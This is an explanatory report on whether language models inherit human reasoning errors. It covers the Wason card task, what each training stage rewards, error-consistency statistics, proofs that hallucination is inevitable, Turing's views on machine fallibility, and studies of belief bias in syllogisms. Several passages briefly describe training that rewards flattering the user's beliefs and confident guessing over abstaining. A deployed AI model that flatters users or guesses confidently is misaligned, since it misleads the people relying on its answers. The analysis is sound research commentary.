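# Whether AI systems trained on human text reason with human errors

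## What the question asks, and how a language model learns from text

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text. Most of the training text comes from people, who make systematic mistakes in reasoning. Psychologists have been cataloguing these mistakes for more than half a century, and the same ones turn up in study after study. A system that learns from what people write might therefore learn to make the same mistakes. This report is about whether that happens and whether it is inevitable.

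Psychologists call a repeatable mistake of this sort a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic departure from a stated norm of reasoning or choice. One of the most famous examples comes from a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

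The right cards to turn over are the D and the 7. Most people turn over the D, but many of them then turn over the 3, which is useless. Either a D or an F on its back would be consistent with the rule, which doesn't restrict what goes with an F. The 7 matters because a D on its back would break the rule. People check the converse ("if 3, then D"), which does not follow from the rule, when they should check the contrapositive ("if not 3, then not D"), which does.

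Fewer than one in ten of Wason's subjects solved the abstract puzzle. Even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on it in work cited by Lampinen and colleagues. Changing the subject matter can make the puzzle much easier. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly pick the beer and the 16.

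Some theorists object that ordinary speakers do not use "if" the way logicians do. If they are right, the usual choice may be a sensible answer to a slightly different question. The objection does not excuse everyone who picks the 3, but whether an answer is an error does depend on the norm used to judge it.

### Three claims that often run together

The claim that language models "reason like us, mistakes included" could mean only that models get some things wrong. It could also mean that their wrong answers are the ones people typically give to the same question, like the 3 in Wason's puzzle, or that models give those answers for the same reasons people do. Here, "human-like error" means a wrong answer of the kind people typically give, whatever produced it.

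An AI system can make errors that are not human errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and two other systems did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Literate adults do not make this mistake. It probably comes from how the model receives text, in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. The paper's central proof gives a more general reason to distinguish model errors from human ones. It assumes training text with no errors and still derives a minimum error rate for models that have completed only the first stage of training, so those errors cannot be copies of human mistakes.

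A system can also make the same errors as people for different reasons. Wason thought that people choose the 3 because they look for cases that would confirm the rule. A model might print "3" because it has seen many forum posts with that answer, or merely because the rule mentions a 3 and does not mention a 7. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), a study of image recognition, illustrates this with two standard sorting methods, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same sorted list but use different steps. Matching output, including matching mistakes, is thus necessary for a shared method but does not establish one. However, if a model and a person erred on the same items no more often than chance predicts, that would be good evidence that they work differently.

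The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) also separates failures that people typically avoid from failures that reproduce human biases. The causes it lists for the biases include the training text, the people who rate answers, and the model's architecture. In the usual architecture, each position in a text can draw only on what came before it, and this alone can make a model sensitive to the order of the options, whatever its training text was like. A psychologist who saw only the model's answers might well classify this as a familiar human order effect.

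### How a model is made, and what each stage rewards

Whether we should expect human errors from a model depends a good deal on what its training rewards, which changes from stage to stage. The large companies publish little about their methods, but the Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, publishes nearly everything. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models from start to finish.

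Pretraining comes first and is much the longest stage. The Olmo 3 models read up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For the larger model this stage, with two short follow-ups on selected text, took about 47 days, against about 9 for everything afterwards. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the procedure then adjusts the model's numbers to give more probability to the token that really came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true continuation:

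penalty = −log(probability of the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a model that gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 for a model that gave it 0.1. The penalty depends on that probability, not on whether the text is true. If 70% of the web pages that pose Wason's puzzle went on to answer "D and 3" and 30% answered "D and 7", a model would get the lowest average penalty by giving "D and 3", the wrong answer, a probability of 0.7. Pretraining can therefore directly reward a model for repeating a human error, in proportion to how often people write it down.

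People may make an error more or less often than they write it down, though. Those percentages are invented, and for a puzzle this famous the correct answer may well be more common in real text, since a page that prints the puzzle usually prints the solution. Textbook authors also publish far more on the web than laboratory subjects do. Errors make up a larger share of the text about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and Kalai and colleagues list the copying of errors from the training text ("garbage in, garbage out") among the causes of models' false statements at this stage.

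A base model, which has been through only pretraining, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about internet gambling rules and plant breeders' rights.

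Instruction tuning deals with this. The developers collect example requests with good answers and continue training the model on them, with the same penalty as before. The training now rewards resemblance to the example answer, so it rewards a human error in an example just as pretraining would, but the examples are far fewer and somebody has selected them. People don't write all of the examples. The Olmo 3 set includes synthetic ones with long stretches of worked reasoning, so a model can also learn an error from another model that learned it from people.

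Developers next train the model on human ratings. In the standard method, a rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Both methods train the model to give answers that raters prefer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. He also lists rater habits that pass easily into the model, including a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the user's stated beliefs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds a preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones,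 and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that raters favour responses that agree with them.

So this stage can reward a human error even if the training text did not contain it. A rater who would have turned over the 3 may well mark down the answer 7. But ratings can also reduce human errors, because raters often recognise a falsehood they would not have thought to correct unprompted. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training after the first stage reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Which effect is stronger on a given question presumably depends on whether the raters know the answer.

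The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open training project, introduced it under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model attempts a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a program checks the answer. The model is rewarded only if the answer is correct, however persuasive it sounds. Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

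In this stage of training, a human-like error earns no reward if the answer key is right, but people write many of the keys, so the keys can contain human errors too. And where the program checks only the final result, a bad argument that happens to reach the right number gets the same reward as a good one. The stage also used to be a small part of training. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the method popular, used about 147,000 processor-hours for it, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. He reports that the share has grown a good deal since.

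### Counting errors and comparing them

Suppose an older model makes 40 errors on a test of 100 questions, and 10 of them are human-like. A newer model makes 10 errors, and 5 of those are human-like. The share of errors that are human-like has doubled, from 25% to 50%, even though their number has halved, from 10 to 5. It would therefore be accurate to say either that the newer model's errors are more human-like or that it makes fewer human-like errors.

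The share went up because the other errors, such as miscounted letters, fell even faster, from 30 to 5. The error rate is how often a system is wrong, and the error composition is the share of its wrong answers that are of a given kind. Somebody who relies on the model's answers without checking them should care mostly about the rate. Composition matters more if people will check the answers, since they are likely to miss mistakes they would have made themselves.

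Studies that compare the errors of models and people often use a different measure, error consistency, which looks at whether two answerers stumble on the same questions. Raw agreement will not do, because two good answerers agree on most questions simply by both being right. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapt a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

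Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. If the two have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, if each is right 80% of the time, chance alone would make both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 0.84 of the questions, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. On a test of 100 questions, each gets 20 wrong, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they miss 12 of the same questions, compared with 4 expected by chance. If they missed exactly the same 20, kappa would be 1.

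The measure registers only whether answers are right or wrong, so a person who picks D and 3 in Wason's puzzle and a model that picks F and 7 count as agreeing. It therefore measures shared difficulty more than human-like error. A large gap in accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. Suppose one answerer is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Even if the weaker answerer misses every question that the stronger one misses, they agree on only 65% of the questions, compared with 59% expected by chance, and kappa cannot rise above about 0.15. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency that earlier work found between people and image-recognition networks to such gaps in accuracy. As models pull ahead of people on a test, a low kappa becomes weaker evidence that the models' errors differ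 in kind from people's.

### Questions without an answer key

All of these measures require someone to know the right answer, but nobody knows it for many of the questions people now ask language models. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of questions that have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling them, but on which argument can still make progress. The class includes most of ethics and the problems of free will and consciousness. Here, "contested question" means any question that lacks both an accessible answer and an agreed method.

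A question can be unsolved without being contested. Nobody has settled whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true, but mathematicians agree that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. There is no such agreement on what would settle the truth of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most overall well-being.

On contested questions, people disagree about what counts as an error because they disagree about the correct standard. For example, people often judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter would consider this a mistake. Many moral philosophers think the distinction is correct, in which case a model that ignored it would be in error. A model that shares this tendency resembles humans in that respect,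 but calling the tendency a shared error takes a side in moral philosophy.

Some errors are still visible. If a model changes its verdict when a case is reworded but its substance stays the same (a framing effect), at least one of the verdicts is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Tests of models on moral questions rely on this. People can also recognize a bad argument when they can't check its conclusion. One argument in the dataset by Cooper and colleagues is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three raters scored critiques of this argument, and they didn't need to agree on whether facts can ever yield values to do so. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise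 only reports what somebody believes, and the raters gave the critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique was that the hidden "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the raters gave it between 0.95 and 1.

Raters do not always agree. On an item about voting systems, four raters' scores for the strength of one critique ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, and the paper acknowledges that some subjectivity remains. This difficulty affects training as well as testing. An answer-checking program has no reference answer for a moral question, so a model has to learn about such questions from its training text, example answers and raters, or from whatever carries over from training on mathematics and code.

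## The view that every intelligent system makes errors, however much it has read

Alan Turing, the English mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, thought that any intelligent machine would make mistakes. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. His claim did not depend on what the machine had read. If he was right, a language model would make errors even if people had never written anything false, and the fact that models err would not by itself be evidence of whether they have picked up human mistakes.

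### Turing on infallible machines

Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. Turing had proved a related result about machines. Suppose somebody builds a machine to predict whether any given computer program will ever stop running. We can then write a program that runs this machine on the program's own text, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". Any answer the machine gives about this program is wrong, so it can avoid an error only by giving no answer.

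The objection was that people must have an ability machines lack, because human mathematicians do not get stuck like this. They look for new methods of proof when a question is hard, and should eventually find one that works. Turing replied that this comparison was unfair to the machine, because we overlook the blunders mathematicians make when they try new methods and give them another chance. We could also build a machine that sometimes gives a wrong answer where it would otherwise give none. The theorems rule out a machine that answers every question and is never wrong, but they do not limit how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

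In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing added that someone who catches a machine in an error of this kind has beaten only that machine. Another machine might answer the same question correctly, and nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, rejects Turing's reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he holds that people can see the truth of formally unprovable statements, so the brain must do something no computer can do, and that mathematicians' mistakes do not affect the argument. The logician Martin Davis sides with Turing. Both accept that machines are subject to this limit, but they disagree about whether people share it.

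The theorems don't rule out an intelligent machine that never errs, since a machine could answer only when it has a proof. Turing gave a further reason to link intelligence with error in a talk of about 1951, where he called a mathematician's mistakes "an unavoidable corollary of his power of sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method". As evidence, he said that the most reliable people don't usually find really new methods.

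That observation is about people, and a machine could avoid the problem in mathematics. Turing noted in the same talk that a machine can check a formal proof. A machine could therefore guess at proofs, discard those that failed the check, and publish the rest. However many mistakes it made while searching, its published results would contain none, provided that the checker and the axioms were sound. Most subjects have no such checker, so Turing's trade-off is more plausible in them.

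Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, gives an example of a mistake that comes from being clever. In a well-known story, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss was told to add up a long series of numbers at school, noticed that they rose in equal steps and used a shortcut. Turing imagined a class that gets several sums of this kind, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, except that the ninth number is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might well miss the change. He would add the first and last numbers, multiply by 17 (the number of terms) and halve the result, which gives 1,887. The right answer is 1,888, and a duller pupil who added the numbers one at a time would probably get it. Gauss could have avoided the error by checking every term, but then he would have lost most of the time that the shortcut saved.

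Turing's 1950 paper also distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An "error of functioning" is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine depart from its design. An "error of conclusion" is a false statement from a machine that is working as designed. Turing expected errors of conclusion from any machine that generalizes from particular cases, since people who do this also go wrong. He wrote that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. When a language model gives a false date of birth, its processors have usually done the arithmetic correctly, so the mistake is an error of conclusion that more reliable hardware would not prevent.

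### An argument from how skills develop

A more recent argument for the same view starts from how anyone gets good at anything. It comes from *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (January 2025), an essay by a writer who uses the name juggins. A superintelligent system is one far more capable than people at almost everything. The essay's argument has four premises:

1. Skill comes from acting, and reading alone does not provide it.
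2. Learning requires failure.
3. There is always a harder task.
4. Generalisation, the carrying over of what one has learned to new cases, is imperfect.

The first premise is too strong as a general claim, though it is plausible for swimming or running a company. Pretraining consists only of predicting text, yet it gives models considerable skill at translation and programming. A system can also learn by acting in settings where its mistakes do little harm. A chess program that trains by playing against itself loses many games that nobody sees, and the finished program does not repeat most of those blunders.

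In one sense, the second premise is literally true of language models. Pretraining penalizes a model unless it gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and without a penalty there is nothing to correct. But giving the right token a probability of 0.6 is a very mild failure, and it happens before anybody uses the model. Together, the first two premises make it likely that a skilled system has made mistakes in the past, but they don't show that it will make more.

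The third premise is false for some narrow activities. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and a program that follows it has nothing harder to move on to. The premise is true for mathematics, and for open-ended activities such as business and war, where the difficulty depends on how good the opponents are. However, a harder task leads to a mistake only if the system attempts it. A system that could recognise the limits of its skill, and had no reason to go beyond them, could decline. The argument must therefore also assume that capable systems will take on tasks they have not mastered. This seems likely, since people build such systems largely to give them new and difficult work.

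The argument then depends mostly on the fourth premise. A system that has mastered a thousand tasks has to treat the next one as similar to some of them, and the resemblance can mislead it, as it misled Gauss. I see no good reason to doubt this premise, but "imperfect" could mean wrong half the time or wrong once in a billion cases. The argument supports the claim that a superintelligent system will make some mistakes, but it doesn't indicate how many.

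### A truth that every model on a list gets wrong

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof that language models will always hallucinate. "Hallucination" usually means a fluent but false statement from a language model. In their mathematical setting, every possible question has exactly one correct answer, and some computer program could in principle produce all the correct answers. A model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, it still answers some question incorrectly. Xu and colleagues put no limit on the amount of training data and assume nothing about the model's architecture except that the model always finishes and produces some output.

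Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It goes as follows:

1. List all the models in some class, with each model at each stage of its training as a separate entry. A program must be able to generate the list, which may be infinite.
2. List all the possible questions.
3. Look up the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on.
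4. Define the correct answer to each question as something different from the answer looked up for it, for example the next number up.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. Here is a small case with three models, where the bold answers are the ones that step 3 picks out:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 4 |
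| Model C | 5 | 3 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A second theorem extends the result from one mistake per model to infinitely many. We define the correct answer to the hundredth question so that it differs from the answers of all the first hundred models, and do the same for each of the other questions. Each model is then wrong on the question that shares its number and on every later one. A third theorem applies the argument to a list of one model, which shows that for any model, there is a computable set of correct answers that it gets wrong infinitely often.

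The proof is valid, but its conclusion is narrow. It chooses the correct answers after the models are fixed, solely to contradict them. It therefore shows that no model would be right in every possible world, but a model in use has to deal with only one. Xu and colleagues respond that their formal world is part of the real one, and this reply has some merit. A user can paste a computer program into a prompt and ask what it will print, and some programs take far longer to run than any model has time to answer. A system that must always reply within a limited number of steps will get some of these questions wrong. But almost nobody asks such questions, and the proof gives no reason to expect a mistake about a simple fact such as the capital of France.

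The view applies to more than language models. If a computer could imitate the workings of the human brain, as Turing came to believe, any given person would also fail on some questions.

### A minimum error rate for models that fit their training text

Other researchers have tried to calculate how often models will err, beginning with Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They point out that a model that gives every possible text some positive probability, as language models commonly do, will sometimes produce a false one. That alone is no cause for concern, since the probability could be one in a trillion, so they looked for a lower bound on the rate.

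Kalai and colleagues (2025) derive such a bound by linking the task of generating an answer to the seemingly easier task of classifying a proposed answer as valid or wrong. They show that a model that could not be used to classify answers well must generate errors.

They begin by turning the model into a classifier. Suppose a question has a certain number of plausible wrong answers. The classifier accepts a proposed answer as valid if the model gives it a probability of more than 1 divided by that number, and rejects it otherwise. We then test the classifier on a mixture, half of it valid answers drawn from the training text and half of it wrong answers picked at random. It can fail in two ways:

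- It can accept a wrong answer. The model must then give that answer a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes generate it.
- It can reject a valid answer. The model must then give a low probability to something that the training text contains. If its probabilities otherwise match the text, the missing probability has gone to other answers with low probabilities. When there are few valid answers and many wrong ones, most of it has gone to wrong ones.

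Adding up the two cases gives the bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the text. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers the classifier accepts and those answers' total share of the text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

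Birthdays are a good test of the formula. A model with no information about when somebody was born gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the classifier accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364. No date qualifies, so the classifier is wrong on the half of the test that consists of valid answers, and its error rate is 0.5. Because it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.9973. If the model picks a date at random, its true error rate is 364/365, also about 0.9973.

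This model had no information at all. To estimate how often that happens, Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, and so can't be worked out from other facts, and count how many appear exactly once in the training text. The reasoning goes back to a statistical estimate that Turing devised. A collector might have caught 100 butterflies, 20 of which are the only specimens of their species in the collection. New species are evidently still turning up often, and the chance that the next butterfly belongs to one not yet in the collection is about 20 in 100.

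Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of these concern people whose birthday appears only once. If users ask 10,000 questions about people's birthdays, with the same frequencies as the text mentions them, about 2,000 of the questions (20%) will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that always names a date will get about 1,995 of those wrong and guess about 5 correctly, even if every statement it read was true and it remembers them all.

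Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none produced the correct title or year. They say their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on the usual architecture, and that it covers reasoning models and models that can search for documents. But it does depend on the conditions above, and a model that finds the dissertation in a library catalogue has information to answer from.

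### Answering "I don't know"

The most obvious reply is that a system can avoid errors by admitting ignorance. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error, because in their setting each question has a single correct answer and "I don't know" is not it, except perhaps for a few odd questions. If we stop counting it as an error, the diagonal argument no longer shows that every model errs, because a model could abstain on its own diagonal question. The proof would then show only that every model either gets some question wrong or leaves some question unanswered, as in Turing's theorem.

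Kalai and colleagues recognise a similar gap in their bound. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would never say anything false. It would also match the training text very badly, since people seldom write "I don't know" after a question on a web page. So δ would be close to 1, and the bound would fall to zero or below. The bound therefore describes models that imitate the distribution of their training text. Later training can move a model away from that distribution so that it makes fewer false statements.

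Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' guessing to tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so that a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and should abstain, while one that is 95% likely to be right can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer.

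Abstention works only as well as the system can detect when it lacks the information to answer. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 birthday questions, the model recognises 95% of the 2,000 cases in which it has no information, but wrongly abstains on 2% of the other 8,000. It then guesses on 100 questions, getting almost all of them wrong, and needlessly refuses to answer 160. Errors fall from about 1,995 to about 100. The remaining errors occur because the model fails to detect that it lacks information, and there is no obvious reason why these failures should ever reach zero.

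A system that abstains too often is also useless. Turing described the opposite extreme, a machine that eventually prints every possible statement. It would print every truth, but its verdicts would be worthless because it would print about as many falsehoods. Sometimes a system cannot abstain. A self-driving car that cannot tell whether the object ahead is a child or a plastic bag still has to brake or keep going, and either could be a mistake.

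### How often, and whose errors

A model that is bound to make errors may still make them rarely. If it failed only on questions numbered 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would fail infinitely often but make just six mistakes in the first million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply to the diagonal proofs along these lines in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but argue that enough good training data can make the probability of meeting one of those inputs as small as we like. In their view, the inevitability results cannot explain the trouble people have with models in practice.

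The probabilities of all the questions people might ask add up to 1, so some finite list of questions accounts for 99.9% of what they do ask. The diagonal argument doesn't rule out a model that answers every question on a finite list correctly.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, while the Olmo 3 models read about 6 × 10^12 tokens in training. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber what any model could see in training. A model therefore has to generalise to new questions, and how well it does so depends partly on how much they resemble the ones it has seen. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) ties the inevitability of hallucination to an open world, where new situations need not resemble the training data. Whether errors are negligible in that case depends on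 the world as well as on the model.

I think Suzuki and colleagues are right that the diagonal proofs give no reason to expect errors on ordinary questions. Their reply has less force against the birthday argument, which concerns ordinary questions and gives an error rate, 20% in the example. Abstention, however, does weaken the birthday argument.

Neither argument implies that the errors will resemble human ones. In the diagonal proof, the correct answer is whatever differs from the model's answer, which could be anything. In the birthday example, the wrong dates are spread over the whole calendar. If anything, the model's behaviour there is unlike a person's, since most people who have never heard of Adam Kalai would not offer a date for his birthday. Gauss's slip and the English child's view of French are recognisably human errors, but Turing used them to show that intelligence brings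 some errors with it. A machine that used different shortcuts would presumably make different mistakes. Nothing in this section therefore lets us predict whether a language model would turn over the 3 in Wason's puzzle.

### What more reading cannot settle

More training text would fix some of these errors. If the model fails to retain a birthday that appears once in the text, a few more mentions will help. But a larger collection also introduces new people, many of whom appear only once, so the share of questions the model has no information about may not fall much.

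Some questions would also remain open however much text a model was trained on. Suppose somebody posted a letter on either a Monday or a Tuesday, and everything anyone ever wrote would be the same in both cases. A model trained on all of it would be the same too. Say it answers "Monday" with probability q and "Tuesday" otherwise. Its chance of error is 1 − q if the true day was Monday and q if it was Tuesday. These add up to 1, so in at least one case its chance of error is at least one half. A better architecture or a longer chain of reasoning makes no difference, and a human historian with the same documents would do no better. A postmark would help, because it would differ between the two cases.

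The same problem arises with general rules. The numbers 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the steps between them are 2, 4 and 6. Adding 16 to the list rules out the second pattern, but infinitely many others still fit. The same is true of any finite set of examples, so a learner must prefer some continuations to others before it can learn anything from them. Most people choose 16, relying on a sense of which patterns are natural.

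On contested questions, such as whether only consequences matter in ethics, human text already contains the main arguments on each side, and a model could read many more restatements of them without getting closer to an answer that everyone must accept. If it answers anyway, its answer depends partly on which answers its architecture and training favor. Much of that training consists of learning to continue text as a person would.

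## The view that models take over human errors from human text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, so a model should learn the common ones. It should then make the same errors as people in the same situations, whereas the arguments that every intelligent system errs don't predict which errors a model will make.

Different writers make different mistakes, so a model that predicts text well has to respond to clues about who is writing. The same model can continue an astronomy textbook accurately and a flat-earth forum post with the errors typical of that forum. Pretraining thus makes a model able to reproduce human errors, but that ability alone doesn't determine which kind of writer the model will resemble when someone asks it a plain question.

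### Popular falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested the argument early on in *TruthfulQA*, with 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. One question is which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get, and the right answer is that there is no objectively correct answer. According to *DISCO* (2025), a later paper that uses the questions, models often answer "Gillette", probably because their training text contains the company's advertising.

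Lin and colleagues tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and a few other models of the time. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The imitation argument implies this result, since a larger model predicts text more accurately, including its falsehoods. If the errors had come from a lack of capacity, the larger models should have done better.

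However, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were base models. Lin and colleagues expected further training towards a goal other than imitation to improve truthfulness more than making models larger would, and the studies that Kalai and colleagues cite suggest that it does.

It is hard to tell from newer TruthfulQA scores how far the problem has gone away, because the questions and answers have been online since 2021 and newer models may have read them. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones, and that a simple classifier can exploit the difference. A model that merely favoured cautious prose could therefore do fairly well when choosing between the listed answers. Lin and her co-authors have since cut the set to 791 questions and recommended a new two-option format. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to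 remove the stylistic cues with instructions that fix the number of negations and hedges in false answers. TruthfulQA remains good evidence that base models copied popular falsehoods, but we can learn little from it about current models.

### Plausible conclusions and valid arguments

A model can repeat a false statement about razors without reasoning, so content effects are a better test of whether models reason as people do. For example, people solve Wason's puzzle more easily when it is about drinkers, and they tend to judge an argument valid if they believe its conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues found both effects in language models.

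Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the second effect in ten newer models. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Some were valid but had a false conclusion: all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats. Others had a true conclusion that did not follow: no dogs are cats, no canines are cats, therefore some dogs are canines. The models had to say whether each argument was valid. When Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered without writing out any working, its accuracy was as follows:

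| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

The model did 39 percentage points worse on valid arguments when the conclusion was false, and about 31 points worse on invalid arguments when the conclusion was true. Bertolazzi and colleagues average the two gaps to get a content effect of 0.348, on a scale where 0 means plausibility makes no difference and 1 means it fully determines the model's answers. When they told the model to reason step by step, the effect fell to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to produce long reasoning, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

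Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models, which represent text as long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers found one direction in this space that separates "valid" from "invalid" and another that separates "true" from "false". The two directions were similar, and pushing a model's numbers along the true/false direction could change its verdict on whether an argument was valid. Across models, the content effect was larger when the directions were more similar. These models therefore seem partly to confuse validity with truth, rather than merely repeating verdicts from the text they have read.

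A model could learn to confuse truth with validity from text that contains no fallacies. People mostly write valid arguments for true conclusions, so the truth of a conclusion is a fair guide to whether the argument is valid, and a model that uses this guide will predict text better than one that ignores it. The guide fails only when someone deliberately writes valid arguments with false conclusions or invalid arguments with true ones, as psychologists do.

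The problem partly persists. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on syllogistic reasoning. A language model translates each syllogism into logical notation, and a conventional theorem-proving program, rather than the model, judges whether it is valid.

### How correct examples could teach fallacies

In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) make a stronger claim than the imitation argument. They expect a model that learns to reason as people do to commit human fallacies even if nearly all the reasoning in its training text is correct. They think the same procedure produces both correct reasoning and errors in people, so a model can't learn how people reason correctly without also learning to make their errors.

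The claim rests on the erotetic theory of reason ("erotetic" means "relating to questions"), which Philipp Koralus developed with Salvador Mascarenhas and others. According to the theory, people treat what they are told as raising a question and try to answer it as directly as possible. This is efficient, but it can lead them to drop possibilities too early.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a card problem. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

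In data that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60% of people wrongly say it follows that Mary has an ace. If John has a queen, Mary has only a jack and Sally has a king, both premises are true but Mary has no ace. John's queen and Mary's jack make the second half of the first premise true.

The theory explains the mistake, and how to avoid it, in three steps:

1. **Hold alternatives.** The first premise describes two situations, one with Mary's ace and somebody's king, and one with John's queen and somebody's jack. The reasoner keeps both in mind and treats the premise as asking which is the real one.
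2. **Filter them by the best match.** The reasoner then hears that Sally has a king and treats this as the answer. The first situation mentions a king and the second does not, so the reasoner keeps the first and drops the second. Mary's ace is part of the situation that remains, so the reasoner concludes that she has one.
3. **Recover lost alternatives by asking questions.** Before filtering, a more careful reasoner asks whether Sally might have a king in the second situation too. That situation now splits into one version where she does and another where she doesn't. The news about Sally fits the first situation and one version of the second, so both survive, and the reasoner no longer concludes that Mary has an ace.

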